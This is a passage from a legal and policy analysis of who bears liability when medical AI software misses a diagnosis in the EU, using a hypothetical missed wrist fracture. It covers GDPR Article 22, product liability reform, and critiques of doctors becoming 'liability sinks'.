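Legal liability means a court can make someone compensate the patient. Professional discipline concerns the doctor's fitness to practise. In France, a disciplinary chamber of the medical profession can warn or reprimand a doctor, suspend them for up to three years or strike them off, but it cannot award the patient anything. Data protection law gives the hospital duties as controller, and the data protection authority can fine it for breaching them even if no patient was harmed. The fine goes to the state. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what each person knew and could have done.

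A radiologist who signs 200 X-rays without opening them deserves blame even if the software was right about every one, but in that case she owes no compensation because her failure injured no patient. A manufacturer, however, may have to pay for a defect that nobody at the company could have been expected to notice.

Article 22 belongs to data protection law and does not assign liability for a wrong decision.

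### Compensation under the GDPR

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage because of a breach of the regulation can claim compensation from the controller, or in some cases from a company that processes the data on its behalf. The damage can include non-financial harm such as distress, as well as financial loss.

The CJEU ruled in May 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, that a person seeking compensation must prove that the breach caused them damage, although the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. A controller escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In December 2023 the court added that compensation is not meant to punish the controller.

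If the doctor really looked at the carpenter's X-ray, the hospital did not breach Article 22, and the carpenter cannot base an Article 82 claim on that article. If she signed without looking, he can rely on the breach, but he must still show that a proper review would have prevented his injury. The hospital could reply that a careful doctor would probably have missed the fracture too. The experiments on automation bias support that reply, since doctors often overlook what the software has not marked, and the more often they do, the harder it is for a patient to prove that the lack of a proper review caused any harm.

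No patient is widely known to have won compensation for a wrong diagnosis by relying on the EU rule against solely automated decisions. Patients would do better to start with ordinary medical liability.

### The claim against the doctor

Rules on medical liability differ between EU countries, but the carpenter generally has to prove that the doctor was at fault, that he suffered an injury and that her fault caused it. To decide whether missing the fracture was a fault, the court compares her with a competent doctor who had the same patient and the same information.

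For a scaphoid fracture, the physical examination may matter more than the X-ray. If pressing on the wrist near the base of the thumb hurts, doctors learn to suspect a fracture and repeat the imaging later, even when the first X-ray looks normal. A doctor who skipped the examination because the software had found nothing would struggle to defend that decision. If she examined the wrist carefully and it did not hurt, she may not have been at fault.

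The software's agreement with the doctor is not a defence in itself. It may help her indirectly, because a fracture that both a careful doctor and good software missed was probably hard to see. But it would count against her if the hospital had warned staff that this software often misses scaphoid fractures.

The French article on informing patients about AI hardly affects this claim. Cécile Théard-Jallu, a lawyer interviewed by Le Quotidien du Médecin, explained that it contains no penalty of its own and that ordinary medical liability applies. She also reassured doctors that the law does not require them to verify that the AI is reliable, but advised them to get training and review their insurance. Her reassurance is about testing the product, and a doctor still has to check the result for each patient.

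Doubt about causation can reduce the award. French courts often compensate patients for a lost chance, so if prompt treatment would have given the carpenter an 80 percent chance of avoiding an injury assessed at €50,000, he would receive €40,000. German courts ordinarily award full damages or none, but they presume causation if the doctor made a gross error that could have caused the injury.

### The claim against the hospital

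In a French public hospital, the carpenter would normally sue the hospital, which is liable for its staff's mistakes. The doctor would pay nothing herself unless her conduct was so serious or so personal that it no longer counted as part of her work. If she were self-employed, he would sue her, and her insurer would pay.

The hospital can also be at fault for how it uses the software, for example if it failed to train the doctors, gave them too little time or ignored reports of missed fractures. Courts will probably use the AI Act's duties for deployers as a standard here, since a hospital that ignores the manufacturer's instructions will find it hard to claim that it took reasonable care. In the February draft of the HAS–CNIL guide, Renner and colleagues also warn that a hospital using a system outside its intended purpose may take on all the obligations and liability of the provider, the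 AI Act's word for the maker. A hospital that builds its own software is both deployer and provider, or at least shares the provider's role.

Such faults are hard for a patient to prove because the hospital holds the evidence. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is only six months, whereas a French patient generally has ten years from the time his condition stabilises to bring a claim. By the time he sues, nobody may be able to reconstruct what the doctor saw on her screen. Renner and colleagues recommend keeping the software's results in the patient's file for as long as the rest of the file, usually until 20 years after the last visit.

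A French public hospital may be liable even without fault if its equipment was defective. The CJEU allowed this in 2011, in the case of a 13-year-old boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery at the university hospital in Besançon. The hospital had only used the mattress to provide a service, so EU product liability law did not stop France from holding it liable without fault, provided the boy could still sue the manufacturer. The same reasoning would probably apply to software.

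### The claim against the manufacturer

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. The EU's rules date from 1985, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether they cover software supplied without a physical product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, settles the question for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. According to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024), the directive's definition of a product includes stand-alone software, software that runs as an online service and AI systems.

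According to Chambers' *Defective by Design*, a claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The damage can include psychological harm (Covington, 2025). The carpenter can easily prove his injury, but proving the defect is much harder.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the manufacturer truthfully states that its diagnostic software finds 95 percent of fractures, the software will miss 5 in every 100 while working as designed, and the carpenter's may be one of them. One missed fracture is therefore very weak evidence of a defect. His case would be much stronger if the manufacturer's tests had shown that the software missed 30 percent of scaphoid fractures and the instructions gave only the overall figure of 5 percent.

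He could also point out that courts must consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so. The directive's preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm. Fracture software is similar in that people take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. But nobody expects a smoke alarm to miss one fire in 20, whereas doctors expect diagnostic software to be imperfect, so a court might well reject the comparison.

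A 2015 CJEU ruling may help patients more. The court held that if a group of pacemakers has a potential defect, a court can treat every pacemaker in the group as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. Copies of the same software version are identical, so evidence from one hospital that the software has a dangerous weakness should count in a case from another.

### Disclosure and presumptions

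The new directive makes the proof easier in two ways. First, if the carpenter presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the product's error rates for each bone. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts must also be able to require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which would help the carpenter if he received thousands of pages of test data.

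Second, the court presumes a defect in certain situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

It would be an obvious malfunction if the software attached another patient's result to the carpenter's X-ray, but probably not if it missed a fracture. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

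Another presumption seems designed for cases like his. If technical or scientific complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, he only has to show that it is likely. The preamble mentions innovative medical devices and machine learning as sources of such complexity. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive does not let a manufacturer pay the victim less because somebody else's mistake contributed to the damage. This limits what the manufacturer can gain by blaming the doctor, which it would probably do on the grounds that it sold the software as decision support and told users to check every result. Courts also have to consider reasonably foreseeable use, and after so much research on automation bias, a manufacturer can hardly call it unforeseeable that a doctor trusted an image the software had not marked.

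It has a better argument about causation. Even if the software had marked the fracture, the doctor might have dismissed it. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who began with a wrong answer failed to adopt the AI's correct one in about a third of cases. But they adopted it in the other two thirds, which would ordinarily be enough to show that a mark would probably have helped.

In most countries the manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. That defence should rarely work when the software misses a group of fractures, since the manufacturer could have tested it on them.

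### The directive's start and national laws

Software that reached the market before 9 December 2026, including everything hospitals now use, generally stays under the 1985 product liability rules, so a patient harmed by it would not benefit from the new directive. A substantial update can bring the software under the new directive, but a small correction presumably would not. Courts will therefore apply the 1985 rules to many AI errors for years.

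The rules also need national legislation. When Reed Smith counted in late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest ahead. Seven, including France, had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Some countries may have adopted their laws since.

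A delay in passing national law matters because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. A French patient whose injury involves software sold in January 2027 could ask the court to interpret existing French law in line with the directive, or try to claim damages from the state for its delay. Both are harder than relying on a French law that implements the directive.

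The national laws will also differ somewhat, although the directive allows few departures from its text. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it. The Finnish and Swedish drafts may make the presumption for complex products easier to use, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

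The new directive covers claims for defective products. In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the damage.

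The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg and AI Liability* quotes the Commission's reason, "No foreseeable agreement", and adds the firm's view that ordinary civil liability and the new product rules should be enough. Parliament's internal market committee had already called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

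The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but points out that the proposal already had poor prospects before the summit.

The withdrawal made only a limited difference to the carpenter, because the proposal's preamble excluded damage that followed from a human assessment when the AI had only given information or advice. The Commission reasoned that in such cases a victim can trace the damage to a human act, so proving causation is no harder than usual. The proposal would therefore have helped mainly patients whose results no doctor had reviewed. The Commission did not account for automation bias, which means that a doctor's act may be easy to identify even when the software largely explains it.

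### When the software was right

Now suppose the software marked the carpenter's fracture, but the doctor took the mark for the shadow of a blood vessel and sent him home. He has no claim against the manufacturer, because the product worked. His claim against the doctor, or against the hospital that employs her, looks stronger than before because there is a record that she received a correct warning.

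A doctor is not negligent merely because she overruled correct advice from software. A court should judge her decision by what she knew at the time, and doctors reject many of the software's flags for good reasons. In the London breast screening study by Warren and colleagues, the arbitrators were right to reject most of the flagged cases, but a court that sees only the case of one woman whose cancer they dismissed may think they were careless.

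Her reasons therefore matter, and the procedure for disagreements that Renner and colleagues suggest could preserve them. A note that the wrist was not tender and that the line continued beyond the bone would help show that she had considered the software's warning, though a note that gives a poor reason helps the carpenter. Without a note, that warning may be the judge's only account of the case.

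### How lay people judge doctors who use AI

The best-known experiments on blame are American, since juries there often decide malpractice cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Each read one of four versions of the case, in which an AI recommended standard or unusual care and the doctor followed or rejected its advice.

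Participants judged the doctor more leniently for following the AI's advice when it recommended standard care. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect her in the same way. Lawyers had expected doctors who followed unusual AI advice to face much more liability, but this result suggests that jurors may be less hostile to them than lawyers thought.

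*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) reports how American adults judged a radiologist they had read about, who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. If the AI had found the bleed, about 73 percent sided with the patient, compared with 50 percent if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79 and 64 percent. Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little or no protection compared with not using AI, but overruling a correct AI clearly led people to judge her more harshly.

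These were short written cases without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. They apply even less directly in most of Europe, where professional judges usually decide medical claims with the help of an expert's report. But hindsight bias can also affect judges and experts, and a software mark in exactly the right place is powerful evidence. To assess it fairly, a judge would need to know how often the software's marks are false alarms.

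### "Entirely responsible" in the French guide

Renner and colleagues write in the February draft that France has no special liability regime for health professionals who use AI. Under ordinary law, professionals are responsible for how they use AI and how much autonomy they give it. They conclude that the professional "remains entirely responsible", even when AI assists. They also want hospitals to remind staff that a human is responsible for the final decision, so that the software does not dilute responsibility.

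The first part accurately describes French law, but "entirely responsible" is misleading if it suggests that the doctor always pays or that nobody else can be liable. A doctor who took reasonable care is not liable for the software's mistake. A public hospital normally pays compensation for its employees' mistakes, and a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product. Renner and colleagues mention a patient's possible claim against the manufacturer elsewhere in the draft. The statement works better as a rule of professional conduct that a doctor cannot excuse a decision just by blaming the software.

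The final guide of November 2026 keeps the general position. Teston reports that, according to HAS and the CNIL, professionals' existing duties and responsibilities still apply when they use AI.

Few countries have gone further than France. WHO/Europe, the World Health Organization's European office, reported in 2025 that 8 percent of countries had liability standards for AI in health. That is about four of the 50 countries that took part in its survey, which was sent to 53, including some in Central Asia, according to UN News (2025). In the same survey, 86 percent called legal uncertainty the main barrier to adopting AI. Countries without special standards still have ordinary liability law, as France does, so patients in the other 46 may still have a claim, but they and their doctors have to guess how courts will apply the old rules.

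European courts have not yet issued a well-known judgment on a patient's claim for an injury caused by medical AI, and the rulings on the heated mattress and the pacemakers are only analogies.

### No-fault compensation in France

Quite possibly, nobody owes the carpenter anything. The doctor may have been careful, the hospital well organised and the software as good as its manufacturer promised. In France, a public fund called the Office national d'indemnisation des accidents médicaux (ONIAM) compensates some patients for serious medical accidents that were nobody's fault. An injury counts as serious if, for example, it causes more than 24 percent permanent impairment or at least six months off work.

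The carpenter's seven months off work would probably make his injury serious enough, but the harm must also result directly from medical care and be abnormal given his condition and its likely course. A scaphoid fracture that heals badly without treatment has followed its expected course, so ONIAM would probably reject his claim.

Renner and colleagues ask France to consider having ONIAM also pay no-fault compensation for wrong AI results. They suggest this only for triage or screening in which professionals do not review every result, so the carpenter, whose X-ray a doctor looked at, would still get nothing.

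A public fund makes most sense for patients whose images no doctor reads. They have no doctor whose care a court could examine, and software that performs as promised may not be defective even when it misses a cancer. If society saves radiologists' time by accepting a known number of such errors, it seems fair for everyone to share the cost. But the fund could make manufacturers less careful, unless it recovered its payments from those that sold defective software.

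The fund would also have to decide which errors to pay for. In Norwegian data, software that cleared 70 percent of mammograms alone would miss 72 cancers, 61 of which radiologists had also missed. If the fund paid all 72 women, they would get more than women whose cancers radiologists miss without negligence. If it paid only the other 11, experts would have to judge whether a radiologist would have seen each woman's cancer, which is hard to do when they already know she has it.

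## Does the rule put the burden on doctors

The carpenter's doctor did not choose the fracture software or set its threshold, and she may never have seen its error rates. But she approved the decision to send him home. Critics of human oversight rules think that her position is typical. Applied to Article 22, their argument runs as follows:

1. In practice, hospitals meet the rule by having a doctor approve the software's result.
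2. The doctor often lacks the time, information or power to check that result.
3. When the result is wrong, the blame follows the approval.
4. The people who design, buy and configure the software therefore face less scrutiny.

If all this is true, the rule moves the burden to doctors and leaves unclear who is accountable for the software. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) comes closest to making the whole argument, but its evidence comes mostly from government offices rather than medicine.

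### Approval as a way to comply

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) explain in *Humans in the Loop* that if the law is more lenient when a human takes part, an institution might add a person without expecting much of them, because this can be cheaper than following the stricter rules. They call this regulatory arbitrage. Their American example is the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some medical software from review by the Food and Drug Administration if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption depends on what the designer intends doctors to do, not on what they actually do. A team at Duke University worked closely with officials to ensure its sepsis alert counted as decision support.

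Article 22 gives hospitals a similar incentive to add a doctor.

A token approval does not legally satisfy the rule, so a hospital that relies on one is itself at fault. But without a prominent fine against a hospital, relying on signatures carries little risk. Crootof and colleagues also complain that Article 22 covers only the last step of a process, not the automated steps before it. They wrote this some months before the SCHUFA judgment, which brought some of those earlier steps under the rule.

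Nobody seems to have counted how often European doctors approve results without really reviewing them. Even without Article 22, most of them would have to approve the results, because health law generally reserves diagnoses and prescriptions for professionals. The incentive exists, but we can still only guess at its effect on hospitals.

### What a doctor can check

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, because she knows nothing about the data behind it. Its recommendation may also make her doubt her own assessment. She can accept the recommendation or override it, but she cannot discuss it with the software as she would with a colleague.

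Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers made a similar point about American doctors in JAMA Health Forum in 2025. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) quotes Myers warning that assistive AI may impose "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". When a hospital buys software to save effort, doctors may get the promised relief only by reviewing the output less carefully, according to AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality.

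The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, says in its policy *Deployment of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024) that individual doctors have no spare time to look for high-quality AI systems, and that nobody else has the job of doing so. It adds that users often cannot detect a system's limitations or biases.

A doctor may be formally allowed to overrule software but afraid to do so. *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), by the national bioethics committees of Portugal, Spain and Italy, considers a system that is certified as highly accurate but gives no reasons for its diagnoses. Always agreeing with the system is safer for the doctor, because if she departs from its diagnosis and turns out to be wrong, she has to answer for the error alone and cannot pass the cost on to the manufacturer.

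The best objection is that doctors already use many results they cannot recompute. Lawton and colleagues themselves compare AI to the automatic analysis of heart tracings, which doctors cannot easily see inside either. Doctors can also be good at catching errors, as the pathologists in the lung tissue trial were, but the dermatologists did much worse, so whether the claim is true depends on the task. There is also little direct evidence about working conditions. The MPS Foundation, a British research funder, notes that studies of medical AI usually look at its effects on patients and rarely at those on clinicians.

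### Crumple zones and liability sinks

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a human operator who takes the blame for an accident they had limited control over. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even though decades of research show that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. If a crash results from the way pilot and automation interact, the autopilot has still met its standard, and only the pilot can be said to have failed. Similarly, fracture software can miss the carpenter's fracture and still perform as promised,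 so the doctor looks like the only one who made a mistake.

Elish also gives a medical counterexample. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technician could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. A radiologist is easier to blame than that technician, because the image was on her screen and anyone can say afterwards that she should have seen the tumour.

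Lawton and colleagues call a doctor in this position a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Under English law, they explain, a patient who sues the developer must identify a defect in opaque software, which requires expensive experts, while a claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The hospital usually pays, but only after a court has found the doctor negligent. *Accidental injustice* goes further and predicts that courts in England and Wales would probably find clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects.

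Doctors can face legal risk whether they follow or reject the software's recommendation. In a passage quoted by Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck*, Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, warns that a doctor who rejects a good recommendation may face allegations of negligence, while one who follows a bad recommendation may become the "liability sink", the person held liable for the software's error. Lawton and colleagues write that serious errors can also lead to depression, post-traumatic stress and even suicide among the clinicians involved. Many recover partly by learning from what happened, which is hard when nobody can explain why the software was wrong.

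However, neither concept proves that European doctors carry the legal blame. Elish writes about public perceptions, mostly in the United States, and leaves liability law aside. English law still has the older product liability rules that the EU is replacing. A French patient would normally sue the public hospital without having to single out a doctor. A doctor who never examined the carpenter's wrist would deserve much of the blame, so the critics have to show that she gets more than she deserves.

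The American experiment on lawsuits against radiologists provides some evidence of this. The radiologist's share of the blame fell little or not at all when the AI had made the same error.

### Less scrutiny for makers and hospitals

Green argues that human oversight policies create a false sense of security, which lets government agencies and their suppliers pass responsibility for bad software to the staff who operate it. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* describes how, in American law, contracts limit the developer's liability, and the rules on negligence and defective products make it hard to trace harm back to the developer. According to Lawton and colleagues, a doctor in England who has to compensate a patient can in principle claim a contribution from the developer, but the developer may have excluded this by contract.

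The doctor's presence can also reduce scrutiny of software before it reaches patients. Lawton and colleagues note that developers can bring software to market faster and more cheaply as clinical support than as a diagnostic product.

The claim that the rule puts the burden on doctors is the weakest part of the critics' argument in the EU. Article 22 puts the duty on the controller, so a hospital that lets software decide alone risks a fine itself, as Uber did. Manufacturers have their own duties under medical device law, and the new Product Liability Directive does not let them reduce a victim's compensation by blaming the doctor.

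The critics' argument is stronger outside court. If a hospital ends its internal inquiry once it has identified the doctor who signed, nobody will ask who set the software's threshold or why she had 200 images to read. It is also still undecided whether the AI Act's oversight requirements, which are supposed to bind manufacturers, will ever apply directly to medical devices. In March, CPME (2026) argued for keeping devices under the Act and signed an open letter on the subject with HOPE, a federation of European hospitals. Two weeks later, CPME (2026) also opposed weakening the clinical evidence requirements for manufacturers of high-risk devices.

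### What doctors' organisations want

In its 2024 policy, CPME asks national authorities to make clear that responsibility for AI errors lies with the organisation that adopts the system, possibly together with the developer. It says doctors must not become the "scapegoat" when the system malfunctions. CPME thinks a doctor can prove only that she followed the instructions and guidelines, and it supports strict liability for AI, so that victims need not prove fault. It also wants doctors to be able to disagree with the software, or not use it, without repercussions. But it insists that doctors keep their autonomy and remain responsible for the final decision.

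These demands are compatible if the doctor is responsible for her own judgement and the hospital for the software. The hospital should answer for it if the software attaches another patient's result to an X-ray, and the doctor should if she ignores an allergy in the patient's file. Responsibility is harder to divide in the carpenter's case, because the software and the doctor missed the same fracture. A doctor could follow all the manufacturer's instructions and still be negligent for not pressing on his wrist.

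The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) is more open to automation. It allows AI to work independently in specific, well-defined tasks, provided this is always "under human accountability". That could include AI reading normal X-rays on its own, but a hospital would still have to decide who was accountable for an image that nobody had seen.

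Doctors' organisations have an interest in the outcome. Crootof and colleagues write that laws sometimes keep a person in a process just to protect a job, which they call the "warm body" role. They find it predictable that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented" intelligence. They add that protecting doctors' jobs may be good, but not if those doctors injure more patients.

People who want to remove the doctor have interests too. Advisory Board (2026), an American health care research firm, describes an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA that predicts superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical tasks by 2030. Its authors are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the researcher Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical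 Care?*, they reject the idea that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". If they are right, removing doctors from those tasks would end the burden of checking the software, but in the EU it would require the patient's explicit consent or a new law.

### The case for the rule

Suppose software that reads scans better than any doctor finds cancer on a woman's scan. She will still want somebody to explain the result, to hear that she looks after a disabled husband and cannot spend weeks in hospital, and to take responsibility for the treatment plan.

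Crootof and colleagues describe two versions of the argument from dignity. In the stronger one, a human decision shows respect simply because a human makes it. In the weaker one, the human matters because of what they do, such as considering unusual circumstances or letting the person affected object. The weaker version suits medicine better. A radiologist who never meets the patient hardly shows respect just by being human, but a doctor who talks with the patient can change the plan in response.

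People also accept decisions more readily when somebody gives them reasons. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. But they warn that a human who doesn't understand the software's result may invent a justification afterwards.

Another defence is that doctors already answer for tests they did not design. A family doctor acts on a potassium level without knowing how the laboratory's machine works. But she is responsible only for how she acts on the level, while the laboratory is responsible for its accuracy. Radiologists who use decision support often have to confirm the result itself. The comparison therefore supports letting doctors rely on well-tested software, as long as they react when a result does not fit the patient, more than it supports making them answer for everything the software produces.

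Article 22 was also meant to give people a say in decisions about them, not to allocate liability. Negligence and product liability law determine who pays, so it makes little sense to fault the rule for not doing so.

Doctors have the same problem in countries without the rule. The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, yet Patil and colleagues describe the burden on doctors there. Lawton and colleagues attribute the burden in England to negligence law, the approval process for devices, and guidance from NHS England that a professional must take the final decision. Repealing Article 22 would probably leave the burden on most European doctors about the same.

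### The rule as one safeguard among several

Most of the trouble comes from treating Article 22 as a complete safeguard. Crootof and colleagues call this kind of mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers add a human because software makes mistakes, expecting the strengths of both. But a human working with software also has new weaknesses, such as automation bias.

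They advise lawmakers to state what the human is there to do, because each role needs different powers. Someone meant to correct errors must be able to change the result, while someone meant to justify it must understand it but doesn't need the power to change it. Article 22 does not specify which role the human has. A radiologist working through 200 images may catch errors but cannot listen to the patients, and the family doctor who passes on the result can listen but usually cannot reread the scan. A patient may need both doctors, and a single signature does not show that either has done her job.

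The rule itself deserves some of the criticism, because it gives the hospital no reason to find out whether a doctor's review catches anything.

### Which repairs would help

Protected reading time would address the complaint that doctors are too rushed to check. In the example of 200 chest X-rays, guaranteeing the radiologist 30 seconds to look at each image marked normal would lengthen the session from a bare minimum of 70 minutes to 160. The extra time would be expensive, but compliance would be easy to audit. More time would not show her where the software is weak, though, and the doctors in the Pakistani trial followed planted errors even with plenty of time.

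Lawton and colleagues suggest that the software could predict the patient's blood test results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, instead of recommending insulin. The doctor and patient would then choose together. This would give the doctor something to reason about and return her to a more familiar role. It suits a choice between treatments better than a search for a tumour, where the prediction is nearly the same as the answer. The three bioethics committees also want doctors to have enough information to challenge the software's reasoning, though explanations have not helped much in experiments.

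The critics' argument starts from the premise that a doctor's approval is enough to satisfy the rule. That would change if hospitals had to prove that review works. Green proposes a similar duty for government agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case. Such a duty would also put the people who buy and configure the software under scrutiny.

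American railway rules offer a model. According to Crootof and colleagues, designers of automatic train control must allow for operators' limited attention and memory. Companies must also write down their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with experience. A hospital could record that it expects radiologists to catch 60 percent of the cancers its software misses, and test this with old images. A small practice could not run such tests alone, so the manufacturer or a national body would have to.

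Hospitals would need to publish both override and error rates for outsiders to see how well the review works. Suppose two hospitals each use software that is wrong on 200 of 10,000 images, and doctors at each hospital override 150 results.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors | 200 | 200 |
| Overrides | 150 | 150 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 120 | 40 |
| Overrides that spoiled a correct result | 30 | 110 |
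| Errors after review | 110 | 270 |

Both hospitals have an override rate of 1.5 percent, but the doctors in hospital A remove nearly half the errors, while the review in hospital B leaves patients worse off. Green also warns against treating overrides as proof that oversight works. Even error rates could mislead, since a hospital with sicker patients may look worse than it is.

A right to a second human opinion would help patients more than doctors. Extending Article 22's right to human intervention to decision support would keep a cursory approval from being final. If 2 percent of 100,000 screened women asked for another reading, radiologists would need about 40 hours at 50 readings an hour. But a woman who feels well and has a normal result has little reason to ask. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* also argues that European law gives no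 guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review afterward. At a minimum, the second doctor should read the images before seeing the software's and the first doctor's conclusions.

The proposals on liability address blame most directly. The bioethics committees distinguish three approaches. The first would free doctors from liability when they rely on trustworthy AI, which may encourage overreliance. The second would make doctors fully liable for every decision, which may discourage them from using AI. The third would compensate patients through a no-fault fund, with developers paying into it or taking out insurance. Lawton and colleagues discuss a related proposal for insurance that pools the risk between clinicians and developers, and CPME supports compulsory insurance for high-risk AI.

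The committees recommend that the hospital be liable by default when harm depends on how its AI system worked, even if no one proves fault. The carpenter would not have to prove that his doctor made a mistake. The hospital could then recover money from the manufacturer, but from the doctor only if she was grossly negligent or acted intentionally. A hospital that expects to pay also has a reason to examine the software before buying it, give radiologists enough time and measure what they miss. This repair could therefore lead to several of the others.

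The proposal would have drawbacks. A doctor with less at stake might look less carefully, although she could still face professional discipline, and a change in who pays would not stop her from feeling responsible. Italy would also have to reconcile the proposal with its 2025 law, which leaves the ultimate responsibility for clinical decisions with the professional. The committees suggest testing new liability rules in a controlled "liability sandbox" before applying them widely. A country that did so would have to explain to patients why their compensation depended on which hospital had treated them.
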